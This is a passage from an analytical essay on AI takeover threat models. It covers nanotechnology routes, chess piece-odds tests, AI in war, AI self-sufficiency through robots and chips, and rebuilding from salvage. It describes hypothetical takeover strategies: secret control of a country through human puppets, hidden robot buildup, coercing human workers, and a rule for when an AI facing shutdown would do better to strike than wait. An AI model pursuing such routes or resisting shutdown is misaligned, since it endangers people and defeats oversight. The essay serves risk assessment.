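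The objection is stronger against plans that require many people to knowingly act against their own interests. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that any message, however well worded, could persuade soldiers or citizens to do that. Weisiger also expects that people who suspected AI propaganda would resist an occupier more fiercely.

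### The nanotechnology scenario

Molecular nanotechnology, which means building machines molecule by molecule, is a good test of these arguments because Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a takeover that depends on it. Yudkowsky presents the plan as a "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades an unsuspecting person to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a crude first nanofactory, which builds what Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria". These run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, spread on the wind and enter people's bloodstreams, then all strike at the same time.

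The plan needs hardly any people, money or equipment, but it requires an extraordinary amount of knowledge. The proteins have to assemble themselves correctly, and the nanofactory and everything it builds have to work, with little or no chance to observe failures and correct them.

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the blogger titotal, a physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale, investigated how far scientists had got with this kind of technology. Titotal traces the idea to Eric Drexler, who proposed shrinking factory methods to the scale of molecules. In the early 2000s, a group led by the theorists Freitas and Merkle set out to build a nanofactory from diamond-like carbon. They planned to start by mechanically placing atoms on a diamond surface and eventually build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to complete three of their four stages by 2023 and to have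 commercial nanofactories by 2030.

They never completed the first stage. One of their papers examined a tiny tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At that scale, a tool has to bond to the atoms, bond them to the surface, and then break away from them. The group calculated that pulling the atoms back off the surface would take less energy than leaving them there. In their simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the atoms four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, the same tool succeeded every time, but titotal found that result hard to believe.

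Two simulations of one tool had given opposite answers, and only an experiment could show which was right. The group's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the relevant diamond surface at atomic scale, so Moriarty's team could not have told whether it had put an atom in the right place. The team turned to silicon, which is easier to work with, and made a mechanical switch. titotal guessed that, at the current pace of research, Drexler's nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

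In titotal's view, better simulation would not remove the need for a laboratory. The equations of quantum physics are too hard to solve exactly for systems of many atoms, so physicists use approximations, and these require far more computation as the number of atoms grows. A high-quality calculation can take a supercomputer days or weeks. Experiments are also slow, because someone has to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong last time. A fully automated laboratory might shorten these delays, but the AI would have to build it without nanotechnology.

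This analysis covers only the next decade or so and assumes that no intelligence explosion occurs, which excludes the case Yudkowsky is most worried about. One reader replied that a patient AI that nobody has noticed could wait a few weeks for each calculation, and that almost unlimited skilled labour could produce much better approximations. The second point seems right, and better approximations would reduce the computation needed and give more accurate results. The AI would still have to find out whether a new approximation was good enough for molecules nobody had made.

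Other readers said that diamond didn't matter because engineered bacteria could do the killing. Someone else objected that this changed the argument, and compared it to a forecaster who predicts that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When the forecaster learns that the boilers are sound, he predicts that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The objector said the ship may still sink, but the forecaster should be a little less confident. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that the prediction had always been that the ship would be sabotaged, and that exploding the boilers was one example of how.

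A takeover needs only one workable route, so ruling out one leaves the others open. But Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology because he thought detailed analysis had already shown what was physically attainable. If he was too confident about that, similar judgements about untested routes deserve less trust.

### Are cells already as good as nanotechnology can get?

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell argues that no superintelligence will ever build self-copying machines that are significantly more energy-efficient than living cells, because cells already copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the minimum possible energy. *Grey goo is unlikely* describes other practical obstacles. A microscopic machine cannot keep one part hot enough to melt material while the rest stays cool, as a 3D printer does. A machine made largely of a rare element would struggle to find enough of it to reproduce,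 and a shortage of iron already limits the growth of many algae and bacteria.

However, energy efficiency is a strange standard for a weapon. One of Cannell's critics remarked that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries passengers. Defenders of the nanotechnology scenario care more about strength, since a machine with diamond-like parts might tear open cells made of weaker material. If Cannell's limit holds, it counts against machines that would outcompete bacteria by using less energy, but it doesn't rule out deadly machines. He accepts that an AI could kill much of humanity with an engineered virus, although he expects it would be very difficult to wipe people out that way.

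### Ten thousand scientists and a billion years

To test how far thought alone could go, one participant in an online debate about nanotechnology imagined 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, working on nanotechnology for a billion years. They could use 10³⁰ FLOP for simulations but run only the experiments that an AI in a hurry could run, which means almost none. He gave them perhaps a 40% chance of success.

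His opponent, who said he ran a company trying to develop this technology, answered that they would certainly fail. He compared their task to guessing how many fingers he was holding behind his back, a guess that a billion years of thought would not improve.

The comparison is unfair to the scientists, who would have a vast literature on chemistry to reason from. His better argument was that to design molecules without testing them, the team needs a model of how molecules react, and it can check that model only against published results. Many of those results are wrong, and without a laboratory the team cannot tell which. There could be millions of ways to decide which results to trust, each leading to a different model.

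Suppose *M* models fit the evidence equally well, and each experiment has a yes-or-no result. Even with perfectly chosen experiments, the team can be sure of finding the right model only if it can run at least

*n* = log₂ *M*

of them. For a million models, that is about 20. A team that tested the models one at a time could need almost a million experiments. Intelligence can save nearly all of these by choosing experiments that each eliminate half of the remaining models, but it cannot save the last 20. An experiment with a more detailed result, such as an image, might do the work of several, so the minimum could be lower than 20. It would not be zero.

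The first participant also argued that the same team, given every book that existed in 1900 and a large amount of video of the world at that time, could probably have designed nearly all of today's inventions to work at the first attempt, though often with far larger safety margins than necessary. His opponent replied that this argument considers only inventions we already know to be possible. Nobody knows whether there is a path from present tools to molecular nanotechnology.

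The thought experiment allows 10¹³ person-years of thinking (ten thousand people for a billion years), far more than any AI could soon do. At Byrnes's cautious figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per mind, that would take about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or 67,000 years on all the AI chips in the world in January 2026. The simulations alone would take those chips about two years. A real AI would have to succeed with a tiny fraction of this, unless its thinking were much better than a human scientist's.

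### Chess with missing pieces

Chess gives a more exact measure of how much skill can make up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player can start with pieces missing. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this against Stockfish 14, a chess program far stronger than any human. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score

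*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. With an estimated rating of 1,100 against Stockfish's 3,549, titotal had roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game.

When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. titotal avoided serious mistakes and traded pieces at every opportunity, which left Stockfish with fewer and fewer ways to set traps. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half of the games. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before titotal got a draw, and titotal first won about 30 games after that. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game. titotal concluded that there is always some disadvantage in resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. A less intelligent AI working with people might therefore defeat a much more intelligent one with few resources.

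The conclusion is sound, but Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent. It chooses moves as if the other player will find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps that a weak player would fall into. It also had little experience of starting a game with pieces missing. Another program, Leela Chess Zero, had the same trouble at first. Its developers' account, *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), describes how play got worse as they removed more pieces, and how a network without one of its bishops seemed to play as if the bishop were still there.

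The developers then trained networks specially for these handicaps, and these did much better. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that one of them beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in a match while playing without a knight. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, reports a win without a rook against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slow games against 17 players for prize money, and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a contest in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight.

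| Program | Handicap | Opponent | Minutes per player | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | Queen | titotal | Not stated | Won 1 of 10 |
| Leela | Knight | Lenderman | 15 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Leela | Rook | Nakamura | 3 | Won 9.5 to 4.5 |
| Leela | Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Leela | Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 | Lost 20 to 14 |

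In the Leela games, players also gained 30 seconds per move in Jerusalem, ten in the Lenderman match, and one or two in the matches with Nakamura and Xiong. Xiong was the only person to win the prize in the last contest, and several other grandmasters failed.

According to the Leela Chess Zero project, a person now needs almost the strength of an international master to break even in fast games against Leela when it plays without a queen. That is well over a thousand rating points above titotal, who had easily beaten Stockfish with the same advantage. Some of the difference may come from the time limits. Even so, an estimate of what a superhuman player needs would have been much too high if it were based on Stockfish's results. Testing an AI before it has practised working from a weak position could lead to the same overestimate.

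More time to think also helped the weaker side a lot. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2,900 against leading grandmasters in fast games, but at about 2,300 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Even in the slow games, players who started a rook ahead won only when their accuracy score was at least 97%.

Leela still loses when its handicap is large enough. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reported beating it after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. He had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games in his life. Once few pieces remained, he could check every move Leela might make, and he inferred that superhuman search is much more valuable when there are many options to search through. Online results may also overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to move on, and many copy its fast pace and make mistakes.

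There are good reasons not to apply these results to war or politics. titotal lists several features of the real world that help the more intelligent side, including secrets, new technology and betrayal. But the AI's disadvantage in resources could be far greater than a missing queen, especially if people discovered it was hostile while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. titotal points out that an AI would find it hard to outthink a missile headed for its servers.

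An AI cannot improve its position just by behaving well and waiting. It has to acquire money, access or helpers, and someone might notice. This weakens one reader's reply that a superintelligence would never let people discover the conflict before it had already won. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* raised a different problem. A losing chess player can overturn the board, but this forfeits the game unless the player can also overpower the opponent or the judges. Outside chess, coercing the judges may be the best available move. The chess results therefore show that skill and resources can substitute for each other, but not how much skill would make up for a given lack of resources in a takeover.

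### Genius and speed in war

Weisiger considers wars in which one country has AI that outperforms people, and argues that enemies limit what any intelligence can achieve against them by learning to be unpredictable. In the simplest example from game theory, two players each choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match. If the other player decides by tossing a coin, a perfect intelligence wins half the time, the same as anyone else. Generals have more than two options and don't choose at random, so intelligence matters much more in war, but an enemy can always remove some of its advantage by being less predictable.

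Weisiger's main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British generals had realized this sooner and moved troops to the Ardennes, they might have surrounded the attacking army. Weisiger writes that an AI might identify the best gamble available, but that the gamble could still fail.

Weisiger thinks cyberwarfare is where an AI would be most likely to outperform people by a wide margin. But Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber abilities against Ukraine and has not disabled Ukrainian society. Critical systems are often disconnected from other networks, and he sees no reliable way for an AI to get around this. Attackers have sometimes managed it. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, but it probably arrived on a USB drive that someone had to carry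 in, so intelligence alone was not enough.

Speed also has limits. A fast AI could coordinate swarms of drones that overwhelm local defences, but in Ukraine both sides have answered drones with jamming and nets. Each side in a war mainly targets whatever gives the other an advantage. Weisiger therefore expects that an army relying on AI would constantly need to replace equipment, and that supply would limit its effectiveness. He also warns that a new military AI might have blind spots that enemies could exploit.

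Weisiger's argument applies best to open war between two advanced militaries. He expects AI to widen the gap between those militaries and weaker ones, and he is not writing about an AI acting on its own behalf. Such an AI would have good reason to avoid fighting a prepared army. But preparing in secret would also be risky, because the AI could not be certain what people would notice or how they would react.

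### Options that defenders have not considered

The best argument for the power of intelligence is AISafety.info's comparison of a superintelligence to a chess grandmaster, which does not require new physics or a battlefield. A weaker player cannot predict the grandmaster's winning moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win. According to AISafety.info, the comparison holds only if there is a large and complex space of strategies in which to find surprisingly effective ones. The real world has such a space, since an AI could make money, hack computers, copy itself, hire people and use their laboratories, and it could combine these methods and pursue several at once.

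This answers much of the objection about experiments. Banks, cloud providers and laboratories that make DNA to order already work, so a plan that uses them needs far fewer trials than one that begins by inventing a nanofactory. Good planning lowers *n* in the formula for *T* by choosing a project that relies on what other people have already tested.

Choice also favours the attacker. Suppose defenders have 500 possible weak points and protect each one with 99% reliability, independently of the others. The chance that all 500 are secure is

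0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

An AI that could find gaps in defenses would almost always have at least one to exploit. Finding them may involve probing, which can alert the defenders, and most gaps would let it into only one system. To gain control of anything larger, it would need many steps to succeed in a row.

Surprise also conflicts with reliability. Defenders are least prepared for a method nobody has used, but the AI will have the least evidence that such a method works. A new combination of familiar tools is a compromise, because the AI can know how each tool behaves and only the combination is untested. This seems a more credible way for intelligence to lower the requirements for a takeover than designing a new kind of machine without a laboratory.

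### What more intelligence could replace

More intelligence would cut the time needed for design and planning, the number of failed experiments and the number of helpers who have to know the purpose of their work. It could also reduce the need for materials and equipment by finding a route that uses less of them. Once an AI has chosen a route, more intelligence does not reduce the physical requirements that remain. Cells, for example, still take the same time to grow. The AI must also either obtain missing information from the world or act without it, and calculation cannot remove the uncertainty created by an enemy's unpredictable choices.

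The hardest question is how many experiments an AI could skip. Researchers could measure this by giving a model only the chemistry published before a certain date and asking it to design harmless molecules with particular properties, without access to a laboratory. They would then make the molecules, count how many work, and repeat the test with stronger models. If the success rate kept rising towards 100%, intelligence would be replacing experiments. If it levelled off well below that while the models improved in other ways, the most likely cause would be missing information. The researchers would have to make sure that the training data did not contain the answers.

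Games that resemble real conflict more than chess does could help measure how far skill can make up for fewer resources. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* wanted to see programs trained to play StarCraft with a handicap. StarCraft is a war game in which players gather resources and cannot see most of what their opponents are doing. Researchers could vary the starting forces, how long human players have to think and how early those players learn they are under attack. They would need to train the program for each disadvantage and keep testing it, because Leela's chess play with missing pieces improved by hundreds of rating points in about a year.

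## What factories, robots and power supply would the system need?

Every AI system depends on machines that people build, power and repair. An AI that killed those people would have to do their work itself. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) tries to forecast when AI systems could do that work. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems with enough chips, factories, power stations and robots to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

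### From quartz mines to data centres

At first, the AIs would only have to keep existing machines running. In Cotra's essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, they do this with swarms of robots that maintain the power supply, chips and buildings. They would need only a small part of today's grid, since all the AI chips in the world drew about ten gigawatts in January 2026, roughly the output of ten large power stations. But power stations need replacement parts, so the AIs would also need a large stock of parts or factories to make them.

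The AIs would need much more to make additional copies of themselves. They could begin by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. Robots would then have to dig high-purity quartz out of specialised mines. Factories would turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and lithography machines would print circuits on them to make chips. The new chips would need buildings and power stations, and the robots would need replacing too. Over longer periods, the AIs would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

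They would not have to match today's output to survive. If factories make *p* chips a year and each chip lasts *L* years, the number in use settles at

*K* = *p* × *L*.

The world added about ten million H100-equivalents in 2025. If output fell by 99% without people, to 100,000 a year, and each chip lasted six years, the AIs would still have 600,000 chips in use. That would be enough to run six million human-level minds at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each. But chip production might not work at all on that scale, because a chip factory needs equipment and materials from specialised suppliers around the world.

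To be self-sufficient, AIs would need enough robots as well as the skills to run things. If people still maintained the power stations by hand, AIs that knew how to do the work might not have enough robots to take over before the power failed. Cotra expects the gap between having the skills and having the robots to be short. She thinks that AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers will race to automate their own work, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks will delay them by more than a couple of years once the AIs are good enough.

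### Extinction without suicide

An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would first have to become self-sufficient, which is much the same as RAND's requirement that the AI keep operating without human support. An AI that didn't understand the consequences or didn't care about surviving could cause human extinction without being self-sufficient.

An AI that controlled living people could have them keep running the power stations. Cotra finds it plausible that AIs could take and keep firm control of the world while still depending on humans for important physical tasks. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI needs machines that can operate without people only if it is to rule a world without humans. It could kill everyone and itself without robots, or become a singleton by enslaving people.

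That essay also describes how an AI might build the machines without nanotechnology or superintelligence. The AI secretly takes over one country through human puppets, has robots build more robots there for about a year, and then attacks everyone else with pathogens, nuclear weapons and drones. A year looks very optimistic, because the robot economy has to become comparable in size to the world economy, and the essay identifies chip factories as the main difficulty. The AI would also have to hide all this from other countries. The essay suggests building underground, where solar panels would be useless.

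### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

People and machines may share the work for years before anyone knows whether the people are still essential. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides this period into three stages, which she applies to one sector of the economy at a time. Let *Y* be the sector's output when people and AIs work together, *Y*_AI its output after removing the people, and *Y*_H its output after removing the AIs. The stages begin when

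adequacy: *Y*_AI > 0

parity: *Y*_AI > *Y*_H

supremacy: *Y*_AI > *Y*.

Suppose a factory run by people and AIs makes 100 machines a day. If it would make five without the people and 60 without the AIs, it has reached adequacy. If it would make 70 without the people and 20 without the AIs, it has reached parity, because losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people. If it would make 110 without the people, it has reached supremacy, because the people are reducing its output. Computer chess has reached this stage, since a human partner adds nothing to the best programs.

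Farming has not even reached adequacy. Cotra estimates that farms would lose well over 90% of their yields without machines, but they would lose all of their yields without people to drive the tractors. Machines can therefore do most of a sector's work and still be unable to do any of it alone. Similarly, Anthropic's report that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research does not measure how much research would get done if the staff left.

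Cotra thinks two sectors, AI research and AI production, will determine how fast the others advance. AI production includes chips, chip factories, their equipment, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She guesses that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would need far less data to learn a new skill, so they could quickly learn mining, electrical engineering and how to control robots. AI production would then reach the same three stages mainly as companies installed the AIs in enough places and built enough robots.

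A barely self-sufficient population roughly corresponds to adequacy in AI production. Cotra thinks a takeover would be "trivial" for any AI systems with that goal once production reaches supremacy, the point at which AIs produce AI better without human help. Producing AI takes so many physical and scientific skills that these AIs would also do better without human help at almost any physical task with a measurable result, including blowing things up. Every country would then rely on a fully automated military.

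However, AIs could become better than people at fighting before governments let them do all of it. Cotra's conclusion requires governments to have handed their armies over to AIs, presumably because any country that refused would be too weak to defend itself. It also requires that AIs in different countries act together, or that one group of them can beat the others. If those conditions hold, supremacy in production is enough for a takeover, and probably much more than a takeover requires, because an AI might gain control while people still did much of the physical work.

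### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagreed mostly about robots. Cotra repeated her forecast that a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of it never happening.

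Lee's main reason is that physical products have spread more slowly than he and others expected. Six years earlier, he had visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major technological breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits held them back. Waymo's self-driving cars now work too, but he expects the company to take years to replace most taxi drivers.

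These are good examples of how long it takes people to turn a working robot into a large business. They are weaker evidence about Cotra's forecast, which assumes that AI will become much more intelligent and that companies will automate physical and intellectual work at the same time. She also thinks superintelligent AIs might skip robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves. She and Lee disagree about how quickly AIs could do that.

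### Hands or brains

Companies already make humanoid robots that walk and pick things up, but Cotra and Lee agree that these robots are not yet very useful. Lee thinks this is largely because of their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions. A robot can learn to dance more easily than it can learn to lift something fragile with the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarised a similar argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thinks that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record the signals people use to control their hands, so an AI has no such recordings to learn from.

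Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, as she believes self-driving cars were. If so, better software could make existing robots much more useful. Collier also mentioned that a robot might not need human-like touch. Self-driving cars make up for poor vision with radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), and a robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared ones.

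Companies that sell robot hands say the hands are improving. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) describes a new hand from AgiLink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, as the first with touch sensing over its whole surface. AgiLink has made more than 15,000 hands of various kinds. Neither fact shows that a robot can use the new hand to replace a bearing or connect a cable. Cotra suggested asking whether engineers could build one excellent hand for $100 million. If they could, the remaining problem would be cost.

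Lee accepts that robots' poor hands might not matter if the robots were cheap and reliable enough. People could, for example, redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. But an AI that had to convert the machines after everyone died would need robots that could do that work with the hands they already had.

### How many robots there are

About 7,000 humanoid robots were sold worldwide for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, which recently began counting them (*Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, The Straits Times, 2026). The figure excludes consumer and military robots. Many of the robots went to research institutions or to companies that wanted data for training AI, and carmakers were testing no more than a few dozen in their plants.

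Other counts are higher. Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* cites an estimate by the research firm Interact Analysis that companies made more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Only about 10% were in real-world use. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put shipments from China alone at over 40,000 in the same six months. The industry body may count a wider range of machines as humanoid.

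Counterpoint's latest figures, reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), put global shipments of humanoid robots at more than 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026. Most of the recent growth came from robots that serve visitors in theme parks, shops and other public places, while factories and warehouses were still testing humanoids. Robots that serve visitors would be little help in repairing a power station, so even an accurate total overstates the workforce available to an AI for a takeover.

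Less versatile robots are far more common. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) counts five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. Lee expects these specialised machines to do most of the work for a long time, while people bring them parts and repair them. He treats humanoids as the best warning sign because those people would be needed until robots could do their jobs.

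Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots were as good as human bodies and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production has begun. If companies ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, as Counterpoint expects, and double shipments every year, they will ship 800,000 in 2030. That is between the forecasts of Smart Analytics Global (half a million) and Bank of America (1.2 million). They will have made about 13 million in total by the end of 2033 and about 100 million by the end of 2036.

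Lee thought it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Ten years of doubling would reach 100 million at about the time Cotra's forecast requires. So they disagree about scale mostly because they disagree about whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start of the trend.

### Robots that break every week

The total also assumes that the robots last. Lee compared the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Robots can't heal as people do, so a worn elbow motor has to go back to a factory. AgiBot similarly told Global Times in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that prototypes, mass production and long-term maintenance are separate challenges.

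Reliability is a serious obstacle while robots break down every few days, but it matters much less once they last a year. With production doubling every year, about half of all the robots ever made are less than a year old. If each robot lasted exactly one year, about 51 million would be working at the end of 2036, so the short lifespan would set the AIs back by only one year. If each lasted a week and nobody could repair it, only about a million would be working.

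Lee's other worry is the small share of work that robots can't do. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. He expects robots in other industries to do 95 to 99% of each job, and companies to then expand production and hire people for the rest. Companies might make money this way for decades without ever building the last machines that an AI would need to survive without people.

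### Skills nobody has written down

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know is tacit knowledge, which they learned from experience and never wrote down. For example, a technician in Taiwan may know that one machine needs certain settings to prevent a particular fault.

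Cotra gave two reasons why AIs might not lose this knowledge. Companies may train AIs to do the technicians' jobs because it is profitable, so the AIs would already have the skills when the people died. AIs may also become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and work out the rest by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure that automating the technicians would be so profitable. He supposed that factories had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix machines. If the bottleneck is expertise that people struggle to pass on, robots that can move like people won't remove it. Cotra replied that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, so the pressure to build and staff more factories will be strong. Collier then asked about the thousands of other products that go into chips and power stations,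 since there might be less reason to train an AI for each job involved in making them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of those jobs, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

Tacit knowledge, the obstacle in Lee's thought experiment, would most hinder an AI that killed everyone without warning before companies had automated the factories. It would hinder an AI less if the takeover followed years of automation, because the AI could watch and question the technicians first.

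### People with earpieces

Before robots can do everything, people might do physical work for an AI. Cotra described an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces. The AI watches each person and tells them what to do next, so the workers don't need expertise. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, although he hoped nobody would put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people.

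Cotra clarified that she meant thousands of people in addition to millions of robots, with the people doing only the odd jobs that robots couldn't. Lee still disagreed because those jobs are spread all over the world. Someone has to climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl through narrow spaces to connect them. If an AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the work that robots can't. He did not know whether the AI would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

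Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If the figure is 30 million, robots doing 99% of the work would leave enough for 300,000 people, and robots doing 99.99% would leave enough for 3,000. Lee's point about location means that the number of people would not fall in proportion to the work. If the AIs relied on 100,000 sites and each needed one person on duty around the clock in three shifts, they would need 300,000 people however little each person did. They could manage with fewer if they closed most of the sites or could wait while a repair team travelled between them.

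The number of people an AI needs matters because an AI that needs millions has to control something like a country. Cotra points out that an AI needing a few thousand, or a few hundred, might manage with willing defectors and people it had coerced. She wants researchers to map every step in producing AI, count the people each step needs and track how the total changes.

### Rebuilding from salvage

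AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself too, because people run the power stations and make the parts that keep them working. Graphics chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with only a few important companies at each step. The AI might be able to learn all this work, but it couldn't be confident it could do it without practising, and people could easily notice an AI making its own chips or running its own grid.

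The argument about practice is weaker if Cotra is right about automation, because companies would then be paying AIs to make chips and maintain power stations, and nobody would find it suspicious. Readers of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the LessWrong version of the argument, gave other replies. One thought that an AI capable of killing everyone in an instant would have secured its independence first. Another expected the easiest path to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some humans around, perhaps for generations. A third worried that a less capable AI might seize computers and power supplies and cause a deadly disaster before finding that nobody was left to do the maintenance it needed to survive.

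Byrnes thinks an AI could survive with far less preparation. In an online exchange, he imagined that all humans suddenly die, leaving one AI as capable as von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair one another. Eventually there would be enough copies and robots to start making chips again.

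His opponent had objected that power grids would fail within days and the AI would have at most two weeks of electricity. Byrnes said he had included the solar panel for that reason. Home solar systems often shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful engineer could work around this with car batteries, wires and other common parts. The opponent, who had missed the solar panel, accepted that such an AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

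Solar panels can last 30 years, so power seems manageable. An H100-equivalent, which could run ten minds at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, uses about 1.1 kilowatts in a data centre. If a panel averages 70 watts over day and night, each H100-equivalent would need about 16 panels. Batteries wear out much sooner than panels, but an AI with no enemies could do without them by shutting down at night.

Chip failures would put a more definite limit on how long the AI could take. Byrnes says that graphics chips can last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust, while AI Impacts gives a lifespan of five to seven years. If half of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 failed every six years, about 15,000 would be left after 60 years. If half failed every 20 years, almost 1.9 million would be left after 60 years, but fewer than 500 after 300 years. Byrnes's opponent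 in the exchange guessed that AIs without an automated economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. At that pace, the AI would probably run out of AI chips first, though it could also use ordinary processors and keep some chips in storage.

Byrnes expects a simpler supply chain to be enough. Today's chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light because it is fast and so cheap per chip. Electron beams can print finer details, and he considers the machines vastly easier to build, but they are too slow for commercial production. An AI that didn't care about cost could make up for this by filling enormous warehouses with them. Nobody has tried to make chips this way without the rest of the industry, so his claim that the supply chain would be much simpler is plausible but untested.

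The robots are the most fragile part of the plan. Byrnes notes that students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can cook a meal when a person controls them remotely. Repairing a robot is harder than cooking, and an AI with only two robots could do nothing more if both were broken at once. Having a few thousand robots would make this much less likely. If each worked for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair took ten hours of another robot's time, repairs would use only about a tenth of their working time. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid robots could manage even if each broke down once a week. The AI would still need spare motors and joints, but it could take many of them from the world's five million industrial robots.

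In a separate discussion, one participant doubted that an AI with 10,000 robots and no people could survive for more than a few years, let alone make new chips. Another replied that he was picturing a desert island, when the AI would have a whole planet of equipment to salvage. The plan is much less promising if each mind needs many chips. Byrnes assumes that one is enough, which relies on one of the lowest estimates of the compute needed to run a mind.

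Salvage also takes time that the AI might not have. Byrnes assumes that everyone is dead, so his AI has "all the time in the world". But even a very lethal pathogen would probably leave survivors, and some of them might find the solar panels and smash them.

AI Impacts considers killing everyone before becoming self-sufficient an unacceptable gamble for an AI with long-term goals. But waiting is a gamble too. Let *q* be the AI's chance of rebuilding if it acts now, and *w* its chance of eventually achieving its goals if it waits. If it cares only about those goals, it does better to act now when

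*q* > *w*.

An AI has a high *w* and good reason to wait if it expects companies to automate the economy and keep trusting the AI. If it expects its developers to shut it down next week, *w* is close to zero, and even a small chance of rebuilding from salvage could make it act.

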